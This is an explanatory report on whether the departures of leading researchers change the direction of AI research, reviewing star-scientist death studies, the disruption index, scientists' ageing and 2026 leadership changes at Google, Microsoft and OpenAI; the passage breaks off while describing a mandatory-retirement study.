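# Do departures of leading researchers change the direction of AI research?

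## What the question means and who directs AI research

Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind, left Google in August 2026 to start a company, Discovery Loop. His departure alone is not enough to tell whether Google, the new company or the field of AI research will change course.

Economists and sociologists of science have studied what happens to a field after an eminent scientist dies, retires, emigrates or changes jobs, mostly in fields other than computer science. Their results matter for AI because many of its leading researchers changed employers in 2025 and 2026, and because much of the field works on a single approach. It is unclear whether the field stays with that approach because of its leading researchers or because of money, hardware and good results.

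A departure like Dean's could change three separate research agendas: those of the organisation the person leaves, the organisation the person goes to, and the whole field. If Google gave up a line of work and Discovery Loop took it over with the same people, both organisations would have changed, but the field might not have. The two organisations are also not fully separate, since Google is Discovery Loop's cloud provider and one of its investors, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Studies of scientists' deaths supply some of the cleanest evidence, but they cannot show how a leading researcher affects a new employer, or what happens when the person who left goes on working as a competitor.

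### Terms

A *dominant researcher* is a scientist whose work, reputation or position shapes what others in a field choose to study. Nobody can observe that influence directly, so studies use measurable criteria to identify these researchers. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015), an influential study of scientists' deaths, classes a life scientist as elite if they meet any one of eight criteria, including large grants, high citation counts and membership of a national academy. For AI, *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds leadership roles and the passing of knowledge between research groups. These criteria fit AI companies badly, because a research head who publishes little but decides which projects get chips could fail most of them and still shape more work than a much-cited professor.

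An *exit* is the end of a dominant researcher's active role in a field or organisation, through death, retirement or a move. A *research agenda* is the set of problems and methods to which a group or field devotes its people, money and computing power. The test is how it uses these resources, because a laboratory can announce one agenda and give most of its chips to another.

A *subfield* is a narrow area of research, in practice usually a set of papers with very similar content. *Collaborators* are people who wrote at least one paper with the dominant researcher before the exit. *Outsiders* are people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before then. Studies separate these groups because an exit can hurt one and help the other.

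A *paradigm* is the set of shared assumptions, methods and standards that guide most work in a field. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who gave the word this meaning, called the ordinary work inside a paradigm "normal science". *Scaling* means improving AI models mainly by adding computing power, data and model size. *Lock-in* occurs when a field stays with one approach because switching is expensive or difficult, whether or not the approach is best. A field may also stay with an approach because it keeps working, and the two situations look similar from outside.

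*Research taste* is the ability to judge, before seeing the results, which problems and methods will be worthwhile. Senior scientists who leave may take this ability with them, though their papers and code stay behind.

### Planck's remark as a hypothesis

The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents "eventually die" and are replaced by younger scientists who have known the idea from the start, not because the opponents are persuaded. This is a hypothesis, though people often repeat it as a finding, and it contains two claims that need separate tests.

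One claim is that established scientists do not change their minds, and another is that new ideas gain ground once the old leaders are gone. On the first, Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists accept paradigm-shifting ideas more slowly than novices. The second could be true even if the leaders were open-minded, for instance if younger people avoided a subfield only because competing with its most famous member looked hopeless. It could also hold for ordinary progress within a paradigm. Azoulay and colleagues looked for it there because revolutions are rare and scientists lose a lot by ignoring them.

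### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The obvious way to test the second claim is to compare a field before and after an exit. Two things go wrong.

Fields rise and decline whether or not anyone leaves. Azoulay and colleagues found that publishing in the subfields of scientists who died peaked roughly two years before the death and then fell. Publishing rose and fell in the same way in similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive, so the fall alone is not evidence that the deaths caused any of it.

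The effect of departures is also hard to judge because people often leave in response to a change in the agenda. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher, helped to found AI Frontiers, a group of about 50 people inside Microsoft Research that worked on AI agents and new ways to train models. *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026), Langford's account, says that in early September 2026 Microsoft moved the group into Microsoft AI, a much larger division whose core philosophy was scaling. Langford then left, as apparently did the rest of the founding leadership. An outsider who compared the group's work in July with its work in December would see a turn towards scaling and a set of departures, and might well conclude that the departures caused the turn. By Langford's account, the change in direction came first. He is one unhappy participant, but the dates alone are enough to make the comparison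 unreliable.

The effect of a departure is even harder to isolate at Google in August 2026. On the day of Dean's exit, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave up day-to-day control of the laboratory. A Google spokesperson said the two moves were not connected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Google's engineers were also trying to catch up in coding, which they had neglected the year before, as Nolan reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). If Google's agenda is different in 2027, Dean's exit will be one of at least three possible explanations, and perhaps not the most likely.

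Studying sudden deaths helps separate the effect of a departure from the reasons for it, because a scientist who dies unexpectedly did not choose to leave in response to a new research strategy. *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* (Si and Wang, 2026) therefore treats such deaths as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes conditions for some people and not for others, much as a lottery would. A study still needs a comparison group to account for the natural rise and decline of fields.

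### Difference-in-differences

The standard method is *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group.

| | Papers in the five years before | Papers in the five years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subfield whose leader died | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Similar subfield whose leader lived | 100 | 80 | −20 |

A before-and-after comparison would put the effect of the death at minus 10 papers. Judging by the second row, the subfield would have lost 20 papers anyway, so the estimated effect is −10 − (−20), or plus 10. By this estimate, the subfield shrank less than it would have without the death. As a ratio, the effect is 90/100 divided by 80/100, which is 1.125, or 12.5% more papers than expected. Azoulay and colleagues estimate a ratio of this kind, with further adjustments for the calendar year, the age of each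 subfield and permanent differences between subfields.

The comparison depends on the assumption that the two subfields would have moved in parallel if nobody had died. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the subfields moved together before the deaths, and in the biomedical data they did.

The unaffected group in the second row is hard to identify for AI. Only a few *frontier labs*, the companies that train the most capable models, exist at any time, and they hire from one another. Nolan reports that Google lost one senior researcher to OpenAI and another to Anthropic in a single week of June 2026. Using OpenAI or Anthropic as the unaffected group would be a mistake, because each had just hired a researcher from Google.

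### Measuring a change of direction

Counts of papers show whether a subfield grew, but not whether its members took up different ideas. To measure that, many studies use an index of *disruption*, the degree to which later papers cite a work without citing the older work it built on.

Suppose that three later papers cite a certain article. Two of them cite the article and nothing from its reference list, while the remaining one cites the article together with some of those older references. Subtract the one from the two, divide by three, and the score is 0.33. The full formula, as *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) sets it out, also takes in papers that cite the older references and skip the article:

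D = (article only − both) / (article only + both + older references only)

With three papers of that last type, the score in the example would drop to 1/6. The index runs from −1, where every later paper cites both the article and its sources, to 1, where every later paper cites the article but none of its sources. Studies usually stop counting after a fixed period, often five years, so that older articles do not have longer to collect citations.

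The three-paper example comes from Larrègue and Gingras (2026), who use it in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* to point out that an article almost nobody has read can score well. They also recalculated results by country from data that Cui and colleagues published in 2026. Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their articles, compared with 34.3% for India and 26.9% for China. Unless Iraqi and Nigerian scientists make breakthroughs at an unusually high rate, the index is picking up something else, such as a habit of citing local work. Other papers, including *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), defend results based on the index.

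A high score is best read as a change in what people cite, which may or may not follow from a change in what they think. This caution is particularly important in AI. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that industry-funded papers cite newer work and less old work than unfunded papers do. If authors drop older references out of habit, the articles they cite will look more disruptive than they are.

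### Who sets the direction in AI

The biomedical studies typically concern university laboratories led by one principal investigator, who wins the grants, chooses the problems and is by convention the last author on the papers. The elite scientists whose deaths Azoulay and colleagues studied had received an average of about $16.6 million over their careers from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Panels of fellow scientists judge the grant applications. Most laboratories work in small subfields that are nearly independent of one another, so the loss of one leader affects a limited area and leaves thousands of other subfields for comparison.

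Computing power is the scarce resource at a frontier lab, and the people who allocate it have the most direct influence on the research agenda. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, has helped set the company's research direction and decide how many chips each project gets. He has described colleagues as very creative in the backroom deals they attempt to get more. The sums are far larger than a biologist's grants. Press reports collected by Epoch AI, a research group, put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1.8 billion for running its models, with a further $1 billion for research compute spread over several years. At Google, an engineer told Nolan, the usual response to an underperforming project is a large reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities".

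People dispute how much freedom this leaves to everyone else. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* cites a person familiar with the company's research as saying that original "blue-sky" work there was tough and that life outside the central teams became increasingly political. Chen rejected this, and said that long-term, foundational research takes up most of the company's compute and includes hundreds of bottom-up projects. The disagreement is probably partly about what counts as foundational, since work on a larger language model might qualify.

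Conference reviewers also influence the direction of research, but more slowly. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences. ICLR, one of the three leading machine learning conferences, asks prospective reviewers to have had a paper accepted there or at one of the other two, so its reviewers have already succeeded by the prevailing standards. Bao, Lu and Li (2025) argue in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* that such reviewers demand unusually strong evidence for work that contradicts what they know. Conferences can still change faster than public funding agencies, whose panels and grant cycles commit them for years at a time.

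Private funders can move much faster than either. Within four months of Dean's exit, Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion to build AI that runs experiments, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*. Companies' money also reaches well beyond their own staff. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) links this money to companies' over-representation at the major conferences and to what earlier researchers called a "narrowing of AI research" to fewer tasks and methods.

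A doctoral student who takes up a method because a famous laboratory has just published it also helps set the field's agenda, even though no manager or reviewer told the student to do so. Citation figures are consistent with this kind of influence. Since 2020 the share of AI papers with industry funding has fallen somewhat, while the field's engagement with such papers has grown, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*.

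When Hassabis stepped back, Google put the laboratory's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, in charge of daily operations the same day, with the same staff and chips to direct. A successor with that much control might keep the research agenda intact or overturn it within weeks, which no single biologist could do to a subfield. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as high-energy physics, where expensive equipment gathers researchers into a few very large teams. The training of frontier models looks more like high-energy physics than like research at a medical school.

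### What kinds of evidence exist

The most rigorous evidence comes from deaths in the life sciences, where Si and Wang recently studied 63 more or less sudden losses of eminent scientists. Retirements, emigration and dismissals supply further cases from other disciplines. Research on AI itself has examined professors who left universities for companies, but it does not always measure research direction. Gofman and Jin's 2019 paper, summarised in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), looked instead at the start-ups that students went on to found. The evidence on the companies consists mainly of histories, news reports and the accounts of people who left.

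No published study has yet applied the star-death design to AI, probably because few of the field's leaders have died early and because companies leave fewer records than medical schools do. The closest study, by Bao and colleagues, followed more than 5,000 machine-learning scientists through the rise of deep learning, the many-layered neural networks that displaced older statistical methods after 2012. Previously successful scientists adapted more slowly, and those who kept to their old topics continued to publish but had less impact. This gave lower-status researchers an opening much like the one a death might create, without anyone having to leave.

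## What happened to biomedical fields when a leading scientist died

After an eminent life scientist dies, former collaborators publish less in the scientist's subfields. People who never worked with the scientist publish more in them, and the increase is largest among highly cited papers. Azoulay and colleagues reported this in 2019 in the *American Economic Review*. Their study is still the most direct test of Planck's remark that new ideas gain ground once the old leaders are gone, since earlier studies mostly tested whether older scientists resist new theories. The average effects are modest, and some shrink or vanish under small changes in method.

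### From a scientist to a subfield

The study starts from 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5% of the relevant American workforce, whom the authors call "stars". Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while they were still publishing or holding grants. The authors call these deaths premature only because the scientists were still active; their average age at death was 61. Of the 452, 229 died after a long illness and 185 died suddenly, and the authors could not establish the circumstances of the rest.

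Subfields have no official borders, so Azoulay and colleagues defined them by the content of papers. They avoided using citations or co-authorship because a scientist's death may change both. PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical research, has a "related articles" function that scores the similarity of any two papers. It compares the words in their titles and abstracts, along with subject keywords assigned by the library's indexers, and gives rare terms more weight. In the 2018 version of the study, Azoulay and colleagues estimate that two papers that share one keyword have about a one-in-a-million chance of counting as related, and that sharing five makes it 255 times as likely.

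Their worked example is Ira Herskowitz, a yeast geneticist at the University of California, San Francisco, who died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. In the five years before his death, he was the last author, by convention the head of the laboratory, on 12 papers. One of them, published in *Science* in 1998, described gene activity in budding yeast as it forms spores. For this paper, PubMed's function for finding related papers returned 72 research papers, some older and some newer. Eight had an author who was a past or present collaborator of Herskowitz, and only 22 cited the 1998 paper. These 72 papers count as one subfield, and the same search on Herskowitz's other 11 papers produces 11 more.

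Applying the same procedure to all 452 scientists produces 3,076 subfields. They average about 76 papers each by the year of the scientist's death, and half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same scientist share no papers. A "subfield" in this study is therefore closer to a single research question than to a discipline such as genetics, and the findings may not apply to a whole discipline.

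### The comparison group and the equation

The study estimated what would have happened without the death by looking at similar papers by stars who were still alive. A comparison paper had to come from the same journal and year, have a living star as its last author, and have a similar number of authors and citations. The two stars' ages could differ by no more than five years. Ten papers met these conditions for Herskowitz's 1998 paper. One was a paper on the hepatitis C virus, also in *Science*, by Alan Perelson, a biophysicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had finished a doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. At the time of the comparison, Herskowitz's paper had 514 citations and Perelson's had 344, which put both in the top 1% for papers of their age.

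The control subfields came from running the related-articles search on the comparison papers, after dropping any that PubMed counted as related to the paper they matched. There were 31,142 of them, belonging to 5,809 living scientists. Each control subfield is assigned the date of death from the affected subfield it matches, so it also has a period before and a period after. At that date, the control subfields had an average of 77 papers, almost the same as the affected ones, although they were not matched on size.

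They estimated the effect with this equation, in which y is the number of papers in one subfield in one year:

E[y] = exp(β₀ + β₁·AFTER + β₂·AFTER·TREAT + f(AGE) + δ + γ)

- E[y] is the expected number of papers, and β₀ is a constant.
- AFTER is 0 up to the year of the death and 1 from the next year on, in affected and control subfields alike. Its coefficient β₁ therefore picks up whatever normally happens to such subfields at that point.
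- TREAT is 1 for subfields that really lost their star and 0 for the controls. AFTER·TREAT is 1 only in an affected subfield after the death, so β₂ is the effect of losing the star.
- f(AGE) allows for the usual rise and decline of a subfield as the years pass from the publication of its source paper.
- δ takes a separate value for each calendar year and absorbs the general growth of biomedical publishing.
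- γ takes a separate value for each subfield and absorbs permanent differences, such as a need for expensive equipment.

The exponential function turns β₂ into a proportional change. If β₂ is 0.082, the death multiplies the number of papers by e^0.082, or about 1.086, a rise of 8.6%. This form can also be used when the count is zero, which matters because 31% of the subfield-years in the data contain no papers. One scientist can account for as many as 57 subfields, which are not independent evidence, so the authors group the data by scientist when they calculate standard errors (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty).

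### Who published less and who published more

Azoulay and colleagues count a paper as collaborators' work if they could identify at least one of its authors as a collaborator of the star. They exclude the star's own papers, so the loss of the star's output does not itself lower the count. After the star's death, collaborators' papers fell by 20.7% relative to the control subfields, while non-collaborators' papers rose by 8.6%. Total papers rose by 5.2%, but the uncertainty range is from slightly below zero to about 11%.

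The percentages are easier to compare with a subfield that would have produced 100 papers if the star had lived. Collaborators write about 11% of the papers in these subfields:

| | If the star had lived | After the death |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a collaborator of the star | 11 | 8.7 |
| Papers without one | 89 | 96.6 |
| Total | 100 | 105.3 |

On average, non-collaborators publish 7.6 more papers and collaborators publish 2.3 fewer. The decline therefore offsets less than a third of the increase, although the authors describe the increase as "largely offset." The better reason for caution is that the estimate of total growth is too uncertain to rule out zero.

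Both changes built up gradually and showed no sign of fading. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) showed the same pattern as papers, falling by about 23% for collaborators' work in these subfields and rising by about 12% for everyone else's.

The division between collaborators and non-collaborators is flawed because the authors could identify only faculty at American medical schools and recipients of NIH grants. A star's long-standing co-author in Heidelberg or at a drug company therefore counts as a non-collaborator. This probably makes the difference between the groups look smaller than it is, because such co-authors presumably also published less after the star's death.

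It is less clear whether science as a whole gained any papers. The authors found that non-collaborators' total output did not rise, and inferred that the extra papers in the dead stars' subfields displaced work elsewhere. But that test covers only scientists who had already published in one of those subfields. The authors explain in the 2018 version that adding later entrants would have meant selecting people based on the effect being studied. This is a sound reason, but the test still leaves out the people who account for most of the growth.

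### What the newcomers worked on

The rise is concentrated among papers that were later highly cited. For papers in the top 1% of biomedical papers by citations, the coefficient is 0.320, a rise of 38%. The table converts the coefficients for non-collaborators' papers into percentages and adds the 2018 version's separate results for anticipated and sudden deaths.

| Citation rank of the paper | All deaths | Anticipated deaths | Sudden deaths |
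|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | +8.6% | +13.7% | +2.6% |
| Bottom quarter | −2.8% | +4.4% | −9.7% |
| Second quarter | +0.8% | +8.6% | −6.7% |
| Third quarter | +3.1% | +9.7% | −3.9% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13.3% | +16.3% | +9.4% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26.1% | +23.9% | +27.5% |
| Top 1% | +37.7% | +39.5% | +36.3% |

The last column deserves the most weight, because sudden deaths come closest to a natural experiment. A star who expects to die can groom successors, which the study calls "intellectual estate planning". After sudden deaths, the overall rise of 2.6% is statistically indistinguishable from zero (coefficient 0.026, standard error 0.048), but the increases in the top 5% of papers are statistically significant and as large as for anticipated deaths. The study therefore gives good evidence that outsiders produce more highly cited papers after a star's death, but much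 weaker evidence that they produce more papers overall. The 38% rise in top 1% papers probably amounts to less than one extra paper per subfield, because the average affected subfield had only about 1.3 such papers from non-collaborators by the year of the death.

The newcomers took up questions at the centre of the subfield but drew on other literature to answer them. Azoulay and colleagues split papers by their similarity to the star's own and found that the number of more similar papers rose by about 10% after the star's death, with no clear change in the number of less similar ones. The number of papers that cited nothing else in the subfield rose by 14%, while the number that did cite it stayed flat. The newcomers' papers also tended to cite more recent work.

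Only about 5% of the references in an average subfield point to other papers in it, so a lack of such references is weak evidence that newcomers rejected the subfield's earlier work. Newcomers also didn't avoid citing the star. Their papers that cited the star increased by 8%, compared with 16% for papers that didn't.

Most of the growth came from outsiders, scientists with little or no earlier work in the subfield. The star's established competitors, who had the most earlier work there, did not increase their output. Many of the outsiders were experienced researchers in other areas, and a disproportionate number later became prominent. In the 2018 version, papers by scientists who would later join a national academy or become investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, rose by 23%, compared with 7% for papers by scientists who never did either.

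Duede and Evans (2021), in *The Social Abduction of Science*, suggest why outsiders' work might do well. Insiders know a theory well enough to notice when a result contradicts it, but they are the least likely to know of patterns in other fields that could explain the result. But Duede and Evans expect discoveries to come from conversation between insiders and outsiders, so by their account a subfield whose star is still active should also gain from outsiders, if they are willing to enter it.

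The disruption index shows little sign of a revolution. Azoulay and colleagues sorted the papers into six bands by their scores. The number of papers rose by 13% to 17% in the three bands from the 25th to the 95th percentile, but did not change among the most disruptive papers or among those that most reinforced earlier work. They compare the result to many "small r" revolutions, in which new ideas come forward without necessarily eclipsing the old ones. Given the doubts about what the index measures, this is supporting evidence at best, but it agrees with the finding on topics. In these subfields, Planck's second claim holds in a mild form, because people with new ideas arrive after the death but work on the old questions.

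### What had kept them out

Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence that stars used their power over funding and journals to keep rivals away. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on NIH funding panels and only three edited journals. Excluding these stars from the data hardly changes the results.

"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" favors deterrence as the explanation for the rise in non-collaborators' papers after a leading scientist's death. While the scientist is alive, an outsider who is thinking of moving into the subfield expects to compete with its most famous member and decides to work elsewhere. The study did not ask outsiders why they had stayed away. It reached this explanation partly by elimination and partly by splitting the subfields in half on various measures and comparing the rise in each half.

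The study used four measures of the star's eminence. For the more-cited half of the stars, it then measured the subfield's coherence in three ways: the similarity of its papers, the share of references that stayed inside it, and how often its authors worked in closed groups where everyone had written with everyone else. It also examined whether the surviving collaborators were in a position to control journals or money. The last column below is a rough calculation from the published figures that treats the two halves as independent. By convention, a value of about 2 or more counts as statistically significant.

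| Measure | Rise in the lower half | Rise in the upper half | Gap divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star's publications | 6% | 12% | 0.9 |
| Star's citations | 4% | 13% | 1.5 |
| Star's NIH funding | 1% | 18% | 2.3 |
| Star's share of the subfield's papers | 7% | 13% | 1.1 |
| Similarity of the subfield's papers | 22% | 7% | 2.2 |
| References that stay inside the subfield | 17% | 10% | 1.0 |
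| Authors working in closed groups | 14% | 7% | 0.9 |
| Editorials by collaborators (a proxy for editing journals) | 16% | 9% | 0.8 |
| Collaborators on NIH funding panels | 14% | −8% | 2.0 |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | 19% | 9% | 1.2 |

All ten differences are in the direction the paper's explanation predicts. More outsiders enter a subfield after the loss of a more eminent star, and fewer enter where the subfield is coherent or where collaborators hold influential positions. By a rough calculation, only three of the differences are statistically significant at the usual threshold, one of them barely. The paper's own assessment is slightly stricter and finds none of the differences in coherence significant.

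The comparisons between subfields are also correlational. Deaths may occur more or less at random, but coherence and funding do not, and a tightly knit subfield may differ from a loose one in many other ways. The paper acknowledges this. The abstract of its 2018 version made a stronger claim, that outsiders were "only entering" subfields that were less hostile to foreign ideas. The table supports a weaker claim, since outsiders' papers also rose in most of the more coherent subfields, but by less.

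Two further results in the 2018 version by Azoulay and colleagues fit the deterrence account badly. First, two of the splits reverse among less-cited stars. More outsiders entered subfields whose papers tended to cite work within the subfield, and more entered where collaborators had sat on funding panels. Second, among stars who belonged to a national academy or held a Howard Hughes appointment, the number of papers by non-collaborators rose by only 3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. If fame alone kept outsiders away, these deaths should have brought in the most newcomers. The link between eminence and entry may depend on the kind of eminence measured.

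The number of papers by non-collaborators rose by 11% after the death of a star younger than 61, but by only 1% after the death of an older one. This fits poorly with the popular reading of Planck, in which the deaths of older scientists free younger ones. Perhaps outsiders had stopped worrying about older stars well before those stars died, or had begun to enter their subfields in expectation of their retirement. The rise was also about twice as large in subfields where activity had already slowed as in busier ones.

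### What collaborators lose

The fall of 20.7% covers only papers in the star's own subfields. An earlier paper, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010), measured the effect on co-authors' output in all subfields, using 112 stars who died suddenly. The co-authors' publication rate, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The samples differ, but the smaller fall suggests that many co-authors moved to other topics after the death and kept publishing.

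A star scientist's death might hurt collaborators because they lose a patron or because they lose a source of ideas. In the working paper behind the 2010 article, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) compared these explanations across 5,267 pairs of a star and a co-author. Co-authors of stars with strong ties to the NIH funding system lost no more than others, and neither did the stars' former trainees. The largest losses fell on co-authors whose topics were close to the star's and on co-authors of the most heavily cited stars. This pattern suggests that losing a source of ideas mattered more than losing a patron. According to a UC San Diego press release, the effect took several years to appear, and collaborations already under way did not suffer. The release also quoted the researchers' guess that when one circle of researchers contracts, "another might expand to slowly take its place",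 which is roughly what their later study found.

Si and Wang's recent study of 63 losses, covering 9,263 pairs of a star and a co-author, found that the co-authors whose topics were most similar to the star's and those whose topics were most distant both published less afterwards. Those in between largely maintained their output. Quality fell mainly among the close co-authors.

A star's own record may be a poor guide to how much colleagues will miss that person. Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, studied the deaths of 149 immunologists and measured how helpful each had been by counting the thanks they received in other people's papers. Oettl then compared the co-authors they left behind with the co-authors of scientists who were neither unusually productive nor unusually helpful:

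| Scientist who died | Change in the quality of co-authors' output |
|---|---|
| Highly productive and highly helpful | −16% |
| Average productivity, highly helpful | −14% |
| Highly productive, average helpfulness | No clear difference |

Any decline relative to the comparison was in the quality of papers, not their number. Help with ideas, such as criticism and advice, mattered more than help with materials or technical work. If the same holds elsewhere, citation counts will pick out some people whose loss hardly affects colleagues and miss others whose loss affects them more.

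The evidence closest to company research comes from *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018), which used American tax and patent records to follow inventors whose co-inventor had died early. Eight years later, they earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down by 15%. The losses were largest in close-knit teams. Most of these inventors were not stars, so breaking up a team that works well together can reduce its members' earnings and patenting even when nobody famous has gone.

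### How well the 2019 result holds up

No independent team appears to have repeated the 2019 study in another discipline or with another database. Later papers have mostly built on it. For example, *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) uses the same set of subfields to study how attention to biomedical ideas collapses. It controls for the star's death, taking the earlier finding as given without retesting it.

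The most useful criticism comes from the study's own appendices. With one control subfield for each affected one, instead of about ten, the rise in non-collaborators' papers drops to 5% and is no longer statistically significant. Azoulay and colleagues attribute this to the smaller sample. The estimate did become less precise, but it also became smaller. With a looser definition that gives subfields an average of 891 papers, the rise is 13%, although activity in that case begins to pick up slightly before the death. Pooling all of a star's subfields into one raises the figure to 28%. Azoulay and colleagues call this very similar to the main result, although it is more than three times as large.

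Deaths caused by competition, such as heart attacks from the stress of fending off rivals, are unlikely to explain the result. Leaving out the 14% of stars who died of heart attacks makes the estimated rise slightly larger.

Non-collaborators publish more in all of these checks, but the size of the increase depends heavily on how one defines a subfield and chooses its controls. The 8.6% figure is best read as one estimate from a wide range.

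Even a precise estimate would not settle whether star scientists hold science back. The 2018 abstract said that stars keep their position "a bit too long". The published article omits that judgement from its abstract, and its conclusion calls the implications for social welfare ambiguous. Guarding a young field may help its members build on shared methods, and the prospect of leading a field may encourage scientists to take risks.

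### Where AI differs

Azoulay and colleagues warn about equipment-heavy fields such as high-energy physics because the rules about who can use the equipment are likely to favour succession by insiders. They could test this only roughly, by looking at the tenth of their subfields that rely on large clinical trials. The number of papers by outsiders rose about as much in those subfields as in the others, but the estimate is imprecise, and a network of hospitals is a poor stand-in for a particle accelerator or a cluster of AI chips.

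An outsider with a laboratory and an ordinary grant could enter Herskowitz's subfield, but could not start training frontier AI models. After a leading researcher leaves a frontier lab, the natural successor is someone who already works there, as when Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis. AI research that needs little computing power, such as theory, should be more open to outsiders, as biology is.

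The biomedical stars mostly deterred outsiders without formal power over them. The research head of an AI company has formal power, which passes at once to a successor, so their departure does not necessarily leave the kind of opening a star's death does.

The authors leave open whether their findings apply to industrial research, where market signals help guide the choice of approach. A company whose product sells may keep its approach whoever runs the research.

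AI may also have fewer outsiders to draw on. The newcomers in biomedicine came from thousands of other subfields and drew on other literature. If most AI researchers already work within the same paradigm, a replacement from a rival company may bring much the same ideas. New ideas would then have to come from academic groups, neglected methods or other disciplines.

Most AI leaders who leave also keep working. Dean kept his reputation when he left Google, so people who hesitated to compete with him there may hesitate to compete with Discovery Loop. His former collaborators can also follow him, unlike those of a scientist who has died. If they do, the organisation left behind might lose far more than the studies of scientists' deaths suggest.

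It is too early to look for a similar effect in AI, because the change in the biomedical subfields built up over five years or more and the AI departures of 2025 and 2026 are at most two years old. The effect may also be hard to see when it comes, because the biomedical studies count published papers and companies leave much of their most important work unpublished.

In the biomedical subfields, outsiders came in after a star died, but in machine learning the shift to deep learning came first and researchers left afterward. Among the established scientists whom Bao and colleagues followed, the number publishing at two leading conferences in a given year fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, then recovered to 841 by 2022. Those who dropped out were mostly junior researchers with few papers, and many had never been leaders in the field. A scientist one standard deviation more productive than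 average had less than half the odds of dropping out.

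## Retirement, ageing and resistance to new ideas

Most leading scientists stay in their field for decades rather than dying in mid-career. If Planck was right that established scientists do not change their minds, these long careers should slow a field down. *Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation* (Cui, Lin and colleagues, *Science*, May 2026), the largest study of the question, supports the weaker claim that the character of scientists' work changes over their careers.

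### How scientists' work changes over a career

The study covers 12.5 million scientists with at least three publications between 1960 and 2020, according to the University of Chicago's account, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026). Age here means academic age, the years since a scientist's first publication. The researchers measured two kinds of creativity. A paper is novel if it cites work from areas that earlier papers had not connected, and disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing its sources.

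As researchers' academic age increases, their papers become more novel but less disruptive. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of 40 years or more, the chance of writing one of the most disruptive 10% of papers fell sharply in every field. The references in their papers also get older, by about one month for each year of their careers. An earlier version, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), gives the figures by field. The last column shows the yearly rate multiplied by 30.

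| Field | Average age of references (years) | Increase per career year (years) | Increase over 30 years (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 12.7 | 0.143 | 4.3 |
| Computer science | 7.1 | 0.096 | 2.9 |
| Biology | 8.4 | 0.072 | 2.2 |
| Medicine | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.4 |

An increase of one month per year is slow. If a scientist stopped reading after their first paper, the average age of their references would rise by twelve months every year. At the measured rate, the average publication date of a scientist's references still moves forward by eleven months a year, so most scientists keep up fairly well. Larrègue and Gingras point out that references across the sciences have been getting older for decades, so part of the increase may not come from the scientists themselves.

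The work that each scientist cites most is better evidence of attachment. It was typically published two years before the scientist's own first paper, according to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news service. The researchers also compared preprints with the published versions and found that older reviewers push authors towards older literature.

Evans, one of the study's authors, told Steimer that older scientists "are largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". The data give this claim only limited support. In the 2022 version, the share of papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15% over 30 career years, and the criticism fell disproportionately on younger authors. But a citation counted as critical if it compared or contrasted two pieces of work, which scientists routinely do without hostility. The team later had an annotator label 20,000 citations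 by a narrower definition, under which the citing author must challenge or question the work or state a different view, but a scientist who disagrees with a new paper may still be influenced by it.

In Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?*, the biomedical engineer Park Jonghwa also questioned whether scientists become more conservative with age. Older scientists may only look conservative because those with disruptive ideas left academia early. This cannot fully explain the fall among the 64,385 scientists with long careers, since none of them left early, though a 40-year career may still favour people who settle into one line of work.

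The disruption result also depends on an index that may not measure new ideas. Larrègue and Gingras argue that the data show only that younger researchers cite differently, and they mention a 2026 study in which disruption indices did not correlate with researchers' assessments of their own work. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) retested the ageing result with three other citation indices and concluded that earlier evidence on what drives innovation needs re-evaluation. The ageing of references does not depend on the index, so it is the safer finding.

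### The end of mandatory retirement

A correlation between career age and old references does not show that keeping older scientists in their posts holds a field back, so Cui and colleagues used a change in American law to get closer to a cause. From 1994, universities could no longer make tenured professors retire at 70. The researchers compared the age of references in American and British papers before and after the change, a difference-in-differences design with Britain as the unaffected group.

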